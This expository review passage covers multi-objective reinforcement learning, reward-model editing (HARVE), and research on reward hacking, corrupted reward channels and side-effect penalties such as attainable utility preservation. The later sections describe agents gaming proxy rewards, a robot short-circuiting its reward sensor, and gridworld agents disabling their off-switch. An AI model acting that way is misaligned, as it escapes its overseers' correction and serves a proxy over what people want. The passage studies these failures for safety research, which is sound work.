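Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) object in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* that normalising each channel separately loses the balance the designer chose between them. They instead divide every channel's advantages by the standard deviation of the summed advantages, which gives the same totals as the "add, then normalise" column above. Their method, GCR-PPO, keeps the channels separate for one more step so that it can deal with conflicts between them.

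The gradient $g^i$ is the direction in which the actor's parameters should move to improve channel $i$. Two channels conflict if their gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, so that $g^i \cdot g^j < 0$. GCR-PPO then removes the part of the lower-priority gradient that opposes the other:

$$g^i \leftarrow g^i - \frac{g^i \cdot g^j}{\lVert g^j \rVert^2}\, g^j$$

For instance, if the task gradient is (2, 0) and the gradient for saving energy is (−1, 1), the second becomes (0, 1). The actor then moves by (2, 1) instead of the (1, 1) that plain addition would give. Task rewards have priority over regularisers, which are rewards or penalties that encourage smooth, economical or stable movement. Two channels of the same type adjust to each other.

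The actor therefore no longer maximises a fixed weighted sum, and its behaviour depends on how the designer classifies each channel. If the foraging robot's designer listed damage as a regulariser, GCR-PPO would delete the part of the damage gradient that opposed getting food, even though the penalty matters when avoiding damage conflicts with getting food.

Munn and colleagues tested GCR-PPO on 13 standard simulated robot tasks and two families of tasks with extra objectives. The table gives the average change in reward compared with ordinary PPO, as a percentage of the mean of the two scores.

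| Method | Standard tasks | Extra objectives | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several heads only | +2.1% | −12.0% | +0.2% |
| Heads and conflict removal, no priorities | +4.8% | −17.3% | +1.9% |
| Full GCR-PPO | +4.6% | +41.2% | +9.5% |

Separating the value heads alone had almost no effect. The full method did better, especially on tasks with more conflict, but more than half of the overall gain came from a single family of running tasks. The full method also lengthened training by up to 54%, and none of the tests used a physical robot.

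### Changing the weights during training

Separate heads also make it convenient to change the weights during training. Huang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) for a two-legged robot with six reward channels. Their rule gives more weight to channels with high average reward, which they take to be easier, and to channels with variable reward. In simulation, total reward began to rise after about 6,000 episodes with one critic, 4,000 with separate heads and equal weights, and 2,000 with changing weights. The robot learned to balance before it learned to walk. But the heads alone made little difference to its ability to climb slopes. The trained controller also recovered from a push on a physical robot, in a demonstration that did not measure a success rate.

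In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a language model, rather than a person, write several weighting rules before training. Every 100 rounds, the model read a summary of the robot's performance on each channel and picked a rule. Across six simulated tasks, the system scored about 6.5% higher than PPO on average.

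Part of that gain came from an extra reward that the language model also wrote. Without it, the average improvement over PPO was about 4.3%. The choice of rule seemed to matter, because picking rules at random gave lower scores than PPO on three of the six tasks. Letting the language model set the weights directly did too. No experiment tested separate heads with fixed weights, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the heads and how much from the schedule.

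In *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL*, Tolomei, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to move a chair by pushing or hooking it with its arm. A robot that hasn't yet found a useful place to touch the chair can learn to avoid it, because moving reduces its reward. The engineers added a reward for reaching promising contact points, gave it a separate value head, and lowered its weight from 0.1 to 0.01 during training.

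The engineers tested one head and three heads, each with fixed and changing weights, and kept the contact reward in all four versions. With one head and fixed weights, the robot failed to make useful contact in 9.1% of chair trials. Changing the weights reduced this to 4.0%. Three heads with fixed weights solved the contact problem, but the robot kept pursuing contact at the expense of stability and tipped the chair over more often. Three heads with changing weights worked best, with a 94.1% success rate. Changing the weights also made training more consistent, cutting the standard deviation of the success rate across five runs from 9.7 to 1.2 percentage points with one head and from 4.2 to 1.0 with three.

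On the physical robot, the combined method succeeded in 40 of 58 trials, or 69%, on four pieces of furniture it hadn't trained on. Tolomei and colleagues traced the main failures to abrupt turns, which disrupted the robot's estimate of its own movement and led it to tip the object over. They tested only the combined method on hardware, so they have shown the advantage of three heads only in simulation.

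### Separate critics, one actor

Each of these systems separates the reward channels in the critic but has one actor that learns from all of them. In most of the systems, the actor trains on a single combined value or advantage. GCR-PPO keeps the channels' gradients separate for longer, but still adds them into one update to one set of parameters.

Once training ends, the actor runs without the critics. Vijayan and colleagues then trained a second network, without critics, to copy the actor's actions using only information that a real robot can measure. This second network controls the physical robot.

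An engineer could therefore delete every value head from the finished robot without changing what it does, as with UNREAL's auxiliary outputs. Saved critics might still help investigate an accident by showing which group of rewards the robot was on course to lose. But doubling one critic's weight would have no effect until the actor trained again.

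## Experiments in changing an agent's drives after training

An agent that chooses its actions from its value heads may still respond badly to new weights, because the heads predict the results of following the old policy. Successor features reduce this problem by storing predictions about several policies, so that the agent can pick the one that best suits the new weights. Simulated agents have adapted to new rewards much faster this way, and animals do something similar when their bodily needs change. A network that gives only one score can also be edited.

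### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose surroundings stay the same while its reward changes. They write the reward on each step as a weighted sum of features:

$$r = \sum_i w_i \phi_i = \phi \cdot w$$

The features $\phi$ are measurable facts about the step, such as food eaten or water drunk, and can simply be reward channels. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of these features that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$:

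$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

The value of the action under any weights is then $Q^{\pi}_w(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$. Each component of $\psi$ is a GVF with one feature as its cumulant, so the agent can learn it by temporal-difference learning. If the agent isn't given the weights, it can estimate them by regressing the rewards it receives on the features.

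If the features are reward channels, the successor features of one policy are just shared-policy heads. Barreto and colleagues' main addition is to store successor features for several policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and choose the action

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_j\ \psi^{\pi_j}(s,a) \cdot w$$

They call this generalised policy improvement, or GPI. Suppose a robot has stored two policies, one learned when it needed food and the other when it needed water. The table gives each policy's predicted totals of food and water for two actions, and the value of each prediction under two sets of weights.

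| Policy and action | Food, water | Value at weights (1, 0) | Value at weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food policy, left | (6, 0) | **6** | 1.2 |
| Food policy, right | (4, 1) | 4 | 1.6 |
| Water policy, left | (2, 3) | 2 | 2.8 |
| Water policy, right | (0, 5) | 0 | **4** |

When only food counts, the robot goes left, which has a value of 6. When the engineer changes the weights to (0.2, 0.8), it goes right, which has a value of 4. The stored predictions stay the same, and the robot needs no further training.

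GPI also avoids endless waiting, because it evaluates each policy on every channel before comparing the policies. In the earlier example with a prize on each side, going left later and going right later are each worth 0.9 in total, so waiting scores 0.9 and acting now scores 1.

### The guarantee and its error bound

If the stored predictions are exact, the GPI agent does at least as well as every stored policy under the new weights, from every state. It can do better, because it chooses again at each step and may follow one policy in one place and another elsewhere. If the predicted values are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, Barreto and colleagues prove that

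$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_j Q^{\pi_j}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With an error of 0.1, the robot could therefore lose up to 2 points at a discount of 0.9, and up to 20 at a discount of 0.99. The bound also requires the error to be small for every state and action. This is hard to meet after an edit, because the new weights may send the robot to places it rarely visited in training, where its predictions are likely to be worst.

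Doing as well as the stored policies is not the same as doing well. A second theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy for the new weights. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $w_j$, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. The agent is thus sure to do well if it has already solved a similar task. For example, suppose $\phi_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, the predictions are exact, and the only stored policy is optimal for weights (1, 0). If the engineer changes the weights to (0.9, 0.1), the shortfall is at most 2.8. At weights (0.5, 0.5), the bound is 14.1, which is useless if the features are never negative, because the robot could then earn at most 7.1 anyway.

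### Transfer experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up objects of three types on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the experimenters drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each type, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Over 250 such tasks, agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies without successor features, which in turn earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

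Some of these agents learned their own features from data that a Q-learning agent collected in the first 20 tasks. They reached good performance sooner than an agent whose features described the rewards exactly. Barreto and colleagues suggest this was because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave the agent more to learn from on each step. However, an engineer who wanted to edit such an agent would have no labels showing which weight to change.

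All the agents kept learning during each task, so the building experiment measures how quickly they adapted to new rewards, not how well they behaved immediately after the change. A second experiment comes closer to testing a change in rewards without further learning. A simulated two-joint arm trained on only 4 of 12 target positions, and the experimenters also tested it on the other 8. As the arm practised the training targets, it improved on all the others, even though it had no specialised policy for them.

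But the arm's 12 features were its distances to the 12 targets, so it had learned to predict its distance from every test target even though it had never received a reward for reaching one. An agent can therefore pursue a drive that had a weight of zero throughout training, provided the designer anticipated the drive and gave the agent a way to measure it.

*Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) develops the same approach to reduce the large amounts of data that reinforcement learning needs. The approach divides a complex problem into tasks that the agent can tackle in sequence or in parallel.

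### Reweighting by bodily need

Animals change their preferences as their bodies change, sometimes without any new experience of the reward. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, rats learned that one lever signalled a squirt of sugar solution and another signalled very salty water, which they disliked. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a condition the rats had never been in. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. An agent with a single learned value for each lever would have kept avoiding the salt lever until it tasted the salt again and found it rewarding.

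*Reward Bases*, a model by Beren Millidge, Mark Walton, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues, explains this by giving each type of reward its own value head and summing the heads with weights set by the animal's current needs. The salt head learns how much salt follows each lever, whether or not the animal wants salt. In a simulation, salt had a weight of −1 and juice a weight of 1 during 100 training trials. Changing the salt weight to 0.5 afterwards made the simulated rat approach the salt lever immediately, while an agent with a single value function kept avoiding it. The researchers chose 0.5 because it matched the rats' behaviour, so the simulation explains why the preference could reverse instantly but doesn't predict how strong the new preference would be.

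Whether the need multiplies the learned value or the reward affects how soon behaviour can change. *Reward Bases* multiplies the learned value, and contrasts this with an earlier model that also has separate heads but multiplies each reward by the current need during learning. In that model, a change in need affects behaviour only after the animal has received the reward again.

The model also reproduces changes in dopamine. In another experiment, rats pressed levers for food or sugar after eating their fill of one. On the first trial, before the rats had received any of the unwanted reward, the lever for that reward produced a smaller dopamine response than the other lever. The model matches this pattern and the responses to several kinds of delivery, but the researchers fitted its two weights to the same eight measurements it was meant to explain.

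The evidence from individual neurons is suggestive, but it comes from only 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. The researchers reanalysed recordings made while the monkey saw pictures that signalled different amounts of juice or banana. If every neuron carried the same general error signal, neurons that responded strongly to the largest juice reward should also have responded strongly to the largest banana reward, but the correlation between the two responses was close to zero. Seven of the 19 neurons responded differently to the two types of reward, compared with about one expected by chance. Most neurons carried a mixture of the two signals, and all of them also reflected the monkey's overall preferences. The researchers therefore simulated a network in which each dopamine neuron received a random mixture of the juice and banana errors, and found that it could still learn correct values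 for both.

One experiment compared this design with a single value by placing simulated agents in a 6 × 6 room with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. When the valuable object changed, the agent with three heads recovered quickly, while the agent with one value had to relearn from scratch. A third agent used the successor representation, an older method that predicts how often the agent will visit each location. It did about as well as the agent with three heads but had to store 1,296 numbers instead of 108.

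Both flexible agents needed some retraining after each change. *Reward Bases* attributes this to imperfect estimates, but another likely cause is that the reweighted heads still estimate values under the old policy. An agent trained to seek the first object learns how often doing so happens to bring it to the second, not how quickly it could reach the second if it sought that one instead. GPI would help because the agent could store a separate policy for each object.

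### What a new weight cannot change

An engineer can edit only drives that a weighted sum of the channels can express. If the foraging robot has heads only for food and damage, no choice of weights will make it keep quiet at night, or prefer berries to mushrooms when both trigger the same food sensor. An agent that predicts visits to every location can express any reward that depends on location, but the number of predictions it stores grows with the square of the number of locations.

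The heads must also have learned something before the edit. Hunger and thirst can affect learning as well as choice. For example, when a rat learns a task while full, its dopamine neurons may later respond as if it had never learned the task. To capture this, one version of *Reward Bases* multiplies each head's learning rate by the square of its weight. At a weight of 0.5 the head learns at a quarter of its normal speed, and at 0 it learns nothing. An engineer who later raised a weight from 0 to 1 in such an agent could find that the head made no useful predictions.

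GPI can recombine only the policies the agent has stored. Suppose the robot in the earlier table could follow a third policy that would bring it 4 units of food and 4 of water if it went left. With equal weights of 0.5, this policy would be worth 4. But the robot would not have learned it by training on food alone or water alone, and the best predicted value among its stored policies is only 3. The robot might still gain some of the difference by switching between its stored policies along the way, but the theorem guarantees only 3.

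Another limitation of actor-critic agents is that the actor keeps favoring the actions it learned after the reason for them disappears. Suppose training has taught the foraging robot to take the detour 999 times in 1,000, and the engineer then sets the weight on damage to zero. The actor would keep taking the detour, even though the short route is worth 9 in food alone and the detour 5.9. If the robot chose actions from its value heads instead, it would immediately switch to the short route.

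More training would eventually change this, but slowly. In a standard actor, the average push towards an action is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. For the short route, this is about $0.001 \times 3.1 = 0.0031$. If the actor had started with no preference between the routes, the push would have been $0.5 \times 1.55 \approx 0.78$, or about 250 times as strong. If the two routes yielded equal amounts of food, nothing would push the actor to give up its detour. Robotics engineers who use weight schedules have less of this problem, because they change the weights while the actor is still learning and exploring.

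One way to edit such an agent without retraining the actor is to use the critic to select among the actions the actor proposes. Saxena and colleagues did this with a frozen policy to compare critics rather than to change drives, but an engineer could use the same setup with new weights. The robot would then have to run the critic while it worked. Their weighting rule also depended on which subgoals the robot had already completed, information that the ordinary VaDar policy does not need. The critic could select the short route only if it was among the actor's proposals.

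### Merging policies and conditioning them on weights

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is also an actor. It generates text one small piece at a time, and after training it usually runs without a critic. Changing its goals therefore means changing its parameters or its input.

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded Soups*, do this by merging. They start from one pre-trained model, train a separate copy on each reward, and then average the copies' parameters:

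$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Someone who wants a different balance can change the $\lambda_i$ and merge again without further training. On tasks such as summarising text and describing images, the merged models achieved trade-offs close to those of models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards.

Merging has no guarantee like the one for GPI, because averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two parameters in turn behaves the same with (2, 2) as with (−2, −2), since both multiply the input by 4. But their average, (0, 0), turns every input into 0. Starting from the same pre-trained model makes such mismatches less likely, because the copies remain similar. The coefficients $\lambda_i$ are still not the weights on the rewards. A merged model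 with equal coefficients may not give the rewards equal importance, so developers have to measure how each setting affects behaviour.

A designer can instead train one policy that receives the weights as an extra input. The weights vary during training so that the policy learns to behave differently for each setting. A language model could receive them in its prompt. This method makes the weights very easy to change after training and, unlike GPI, can produce compromises that no stored policy contains.

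The drawback is that the network has to learn what each setting means. *Reward Bases* raises three objections to a similar design, in which an animal's bodily state is an input to a single value function. Learning takes longer because the network doesn't know in advance how needs affect value, the number of possible states grows, and nothing ensures sensible behaviour for needs the animal has never experienced. Robinson and Berridge's rats had never lacked salt, so a network like this would have had no examples of salt deficiency to learn from. Separate heads can respond correctly to a new weight because the designer has built in the rule for adding their values together.

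### Editing a model with a single score

Chatbots usually learn from a reward model, a network that scores responses after training on people's judgements of which responses are better. Most reward models output a single number, so there are no separate channels to reweight. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, show that such a model can be edited anyway. The last step of the network computes

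$$r = w_r \cdot h$$

where $h$ is a long list of internal features of the response and $w_r$ is a fixed list of weights. This is the same formula that Barreto and colleagues use for reward, except that nobody has named the features.

Liu and colleagues wanted reward models to stop preferring responses that look good but contain a serious flaw. They collected 1,203 pairs of responses. Each pair had a good response and a "hacked" one that was similar in style but flawed in one of 13 ways, such as citing fake authorities or leaving out necessary caveats. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, lawyers helped prepare the good responses, a language model rewrote them to introduce the flaws, and law students checked the results. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark.

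Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good response above the hacked one in 68–84% of test pairs. But each model did poorly on some kinds of pairs. One scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs where the hacked response left out caveats.

To edit a reward model, HARVE uses the three or four kinds of flaw in the professional pairs that fool it most. For each kind, it takes the training pairs where the model preferred the hacked response, and averages the difference in $h$ between the hacked and good versions. This gives a direction in the space of features that the model wrongly rewards. HARVE then subtracts the part of $w_r$ that lies along these directions:

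$$w_r^{\text{new}} = w_r - \alpha P w_r$$

$P$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose responses are scored on two features, confident tone and correctness, with weights (3, 4). A good response with features (1, 2) scores 11, and a hacked one with features (3, 1) scores 13. If the direction to remove is confident tone and $\alpha = 1$, the weights become (0, 4), and the good response scores 8 while the hacked one scores 4.

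The edit removes the reward for confidence even when confidence is justified. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each model using separate validation data. Every value was above 1, which goes beyond removing the reward and makes the model penalise confidence. At the highest value, 2.5, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the original reward.

The table gives the average share of pairs in which the eight models preferred the better response, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results for each model. The fine-tuned models received further training on ordinary comparisons and pairs from the new benchmark, in a ratio of 5 to 1. Liu and colleagues also used the hardest part of RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models.

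| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that HARVE targeted | 62.3% | 69.6% | **86.2%** |
| Other flaws | 79.9% | **82.1%** | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard set | 56.4% | 57.0% | **61.7%** |

HARVE greatly improved the models' judgement of the targeted flaws without any training, using only about 20 training pairs per kind of flaw. The average gains Liu and colleagues report in their text, 21.1 points on targeted flaws and 2.4 on RM-Bench, are smaller than those in their detailed results. Three of the eight models got worse on the other flaws, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, although Liu and colleagues write that every model improved.

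The side effects were larger in individual categories than on average. On RM-Bench, one model's accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat and from 26% to 47% on code, but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics. Another model improved on code and got worse at chat and at judging safe responses. An engineer who lowers the weight on a named channel can at least tell which drive has become weaker, whereas one who uses HARVE can discover what else has changed only by testing for it.

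It is hard to say what these directions represent. Liu and colleagues estimated a general style direction by comparing long and short responses, and found that it overlapped considerably with the directions that HARVE removes. Removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part of HARVE's directions that did not overlap with style raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. The fault that HARVE corrects therefore involves more than a bias toward polished writing, but it is not separate enough from style for an engineer to have put it on its own channel.

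HARVE changes only the reward model's scores, so a chatbot that had already learned to leave out caveats would keep doing so until someone trained it again with the edited reward model. Liu and colleagues did not test whether this retraining would produce a better chatbot. Retraining would also be a harder test than the benchmark, because it would push the chatbot toward any flaw that the edited model still rewards.

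## Tests against side effects and faulty rewards in simulated agents

HARVE repairs a reward model once someone knows which flaws it rewards, but often nobody knows in advance what a reward leaves out or gets wrong. Designers have a theoretical reason to add a reward channel for everything people value, but channels that look accurate can still mislead an agent. In small simulated worlds, agents that learned extra value functions caused fewer side effects, even when those functions measured nothing that people care about.

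### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward, which captures what people want, with a proxy, which the agent maximises. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total of true reward and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its expected total on the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that

$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

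An agent that moved from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then gain on the proxy while doing worse at what people want.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always or never cleans a given room, but hackable if it can choose at random. Switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the bedroom, half the time, raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

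Skalse and colleagues' main result is that this problem is almost universal. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. The same is true if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy or nearly deterministic. This is because an agent can trade a little of one outcome for a little of another by slightly changing the probabilities of its actions. If the two rewards assign different relative values to those outcomes, some trade will raise one reward and lower the other. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that still makes useful distinctions between them.

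The result applies even when every channel is present and accurate. Suppose a point of food and a point of damage matter equally in the true reward, but the designer gives damage a weight of 1.1. Giving up 1.05 points of food to avoid 1 point of damage then raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers the true reward by 0.05. The loss is tiny, which shows how strict the definition is. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this strictness and point out that a hackable proxy may never lead to actual hacking.

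The definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is more lenient. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy with the slightly wrong weight on damage would usually not count as hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under its assumptions, that its repaired rewards are not hackable.

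### Rewards that leave something out

An agent has no reason to preserve something its reward omits, and may have a reason to use it up. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a content recommendation system. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100.

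Suppose the attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement. At first the system raises the total, possibly to its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). But the proxy is highest at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the total is only 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculations, rewarding any two attributes eventually left people worse off than at the start.

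They also prove a general version, in which the true value can fall below any level one cares to name. It makes these assumptions:

- The attributes compete for resources, so reducing an omitted attribute always allows the agent to increase a rewarded one.
- Returns diminish, so pushing any attribute far enough eventually costs more than it is worth.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
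- The agent keeps optimising until it gets as much proxy reward as it can.

This is an argument for more channels, but the theorem applies to a robot with nine of the ten channels it needs just as it does to a robot with one. Even one missing channel can cause the same failure in the long run.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The agent could hold constant the attributes that the proxy reward omits while it improves the others, or people could regularly update the proxy to reward whichever attributes matter most at the time. The second remedy works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Combining the two leads to the best possible state. Separate reward channels would make the updates easier.

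Their model assumes that the agent measures each rewarded attribute correctly. If pebbles trigger the foraging robot's food sensor and are easier to find than food, the robot can raise the reading by collecting pebbles instead of food. Real food is then an omitted attribute, even though one channel is labelled "food".

An extra reward channel can also lead an agent to pursue a means as if it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can use an intermediate goal to reach a final goal worth $M$ points. After reaching the final goal, it spends a long time in a state with no reward. The true reward for staying at the intermediate goal is −1 per step, but the proxy reward is $M/20$. Suppose $M = 100$ and each trip to the final goal takes 1,000 steps, including the unrewarded period. On the proxy, staying at the intermediate goal earns 5 points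 per step, while repeated trips to the final goal earn only about 0.1. The agent therefore stays at the intermediate goal and loses true reward on every step. Similarly, if the foraging robot's owner wants it charged only so that it can find food, a separate reward for charge may teach it to sit at its charger.

### Cross-checking a corrupted reward

A reward may also be accurate in most states and badly wrong in a few. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that receives the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They model this with a corruption function that turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes.

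Without further assumptions, no agent can solve this problem. For every possible world there is another with the same observed rewards and the opposite true rewards, so the robot can't tell whether the true reward for showering is high or low. Everitt and colleagues prove that even with the assumption that only a few states are corrupt, an agent that treats its rewards as evidence and tries to work out which ones are corrupt can do almost as badly as possible. Such an agent learns about the shower only while standing in it, so it never encounters evidence against the high reward it observes there.

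The agent can solve the problem by cross-checking if it can learn about the reward in one state while it is in another. Suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get a report from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. If at most one state is corrupt, reports from three different states are enough, because at least two will be accurate and agree. The household robot could, for instance, ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

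This is weaker support for separate reward channels than it might seem, because food and damage channels measure different things and so can't be used to check each other. An agent could take a majority vote among three sensors that all measured food, but the theorem depends on the number of places where the agent receives its reports, not the number of sensors. If the shower short-circuits everything on the robot, three sensors are no better than one. The rule for combining the readings also matters. If the sensors read 1, 1 and 100, the median is 1 but the average is 34.

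Everitt and colleagues tested a different remedy, quantilisation, which needs no extra information. A quantilising agent explores, then picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. On a small grid, one tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four other tiles were truly worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs, using the best of three thresholds for the quantilising agent.

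| Good tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better on average, but its results varied widely because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile and stayed there. The experiments didn't test cross-checking.

### Attainable utility preservation

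Holding omitted attributes constant is difficult if nobody can list them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose protecting the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and learns a value function $Q_i$ for each. It then penalises any action that changes these values, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

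$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose two auxiliary values are 10 and 6 if the robot does nothing, and 8 and 7 if it knocks over a vase. The absolute changes add up to 3, which is about 0.19 of the original total of 16. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the robot loses about 0.13 points for knocking over the vase.

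The auxiliary value functions are separate-policy heads, which suits AUP because its penalty depends on how much auxiliary reward the agent could obtain rather than how much it will obtain. The agent never pursues the auxiliary rewards.

The penalty covers both increases and decreases in the agent's ability to pursue goals. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it from doing so.

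Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. The agent could cause harm by irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The reward function had no term for any of these side effects. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome. Relative reachability (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*) penalises the agent for making states harder to reach.

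| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP without a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with a perfect model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each auxiliary reward function assigned random numbers to states. Turner and colleagues used 30 such functions by default but found that five were enough. They suggest that this works because the values of different goals are correlated. An agent stuck in a corner has more difficulty reaching most states, so getting stuck can reduce the reward it could obtain even for a random goal.

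AUP without a model failed the off-switch test because each head's values are calculated as if the agent will follow that head's policy from the next step on. The agent had two steps to disable the switch, so for a head trained on a reward for staying on, the value of doing nothing on the first step still included disabling the switch on the second. With an auxiliary reward of 1 per step while switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on forever and shutting down is $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. The version with a model avoids this by simulating several more steps of doing nothing before comparing the values.

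The vase test exposed a different flaw in relative reachability, which compared the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so after collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty. The tested version of AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the current state, so it gives the agent no incentive to put the vase back.

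### From gridworlds to SafeLife

SafeLife is a much larger game, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. Its designers wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that methods like AUP needed further research before they could handle large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, which was the output of a network they trained to compress what the agent sees into one number.

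The agent had to build or remove certain patterns, and the experimenters counted damage to green cells, which did not affect its task reward. The table compares PPO with the AUP penalty to PPO without it.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| Same, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
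| Remove patterns in a static world | About 75% | About the same |

AUP's reductions in side effects are substantial for a method that never learns which cells matter, but their size is uncertain. In another set of runs on the first task, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28% as many. In the main comparison, the researchers also tested each agent on the levels it had trained on.

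Agents trained with a simpler penalty, on every cell that differed from the start, did less damage than AUP agents on two of the static tasks but earned less task reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP still worked because it doesn't penalize an agent for doing nothing while the world changes.

In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary functions had reduced side effects without harming task performance, but in SafeLife, using four or eight did not have the effect Turner and colleagues expected. They also found that functions built from more complex summaries of the screen were harder to learn. A badly learned value function makes the penalty less meaningful, so ten inaccurate value functions could protect against side effects less well than one accurate one.

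Choosing the penalty weight $\lambda$ is also difficult. In the gridworlds, the agent never reached its goal when $\lambda$ was above 1. In SafeLife, it became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher settings. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces the main unsolved problems with such penalties to basic design choices. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent operates, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates. This guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. The paper also replaces the auxiliary value functions with scores of any kind. The guarantee still requires someone to define an undesirable outcome and detect it when it happens.

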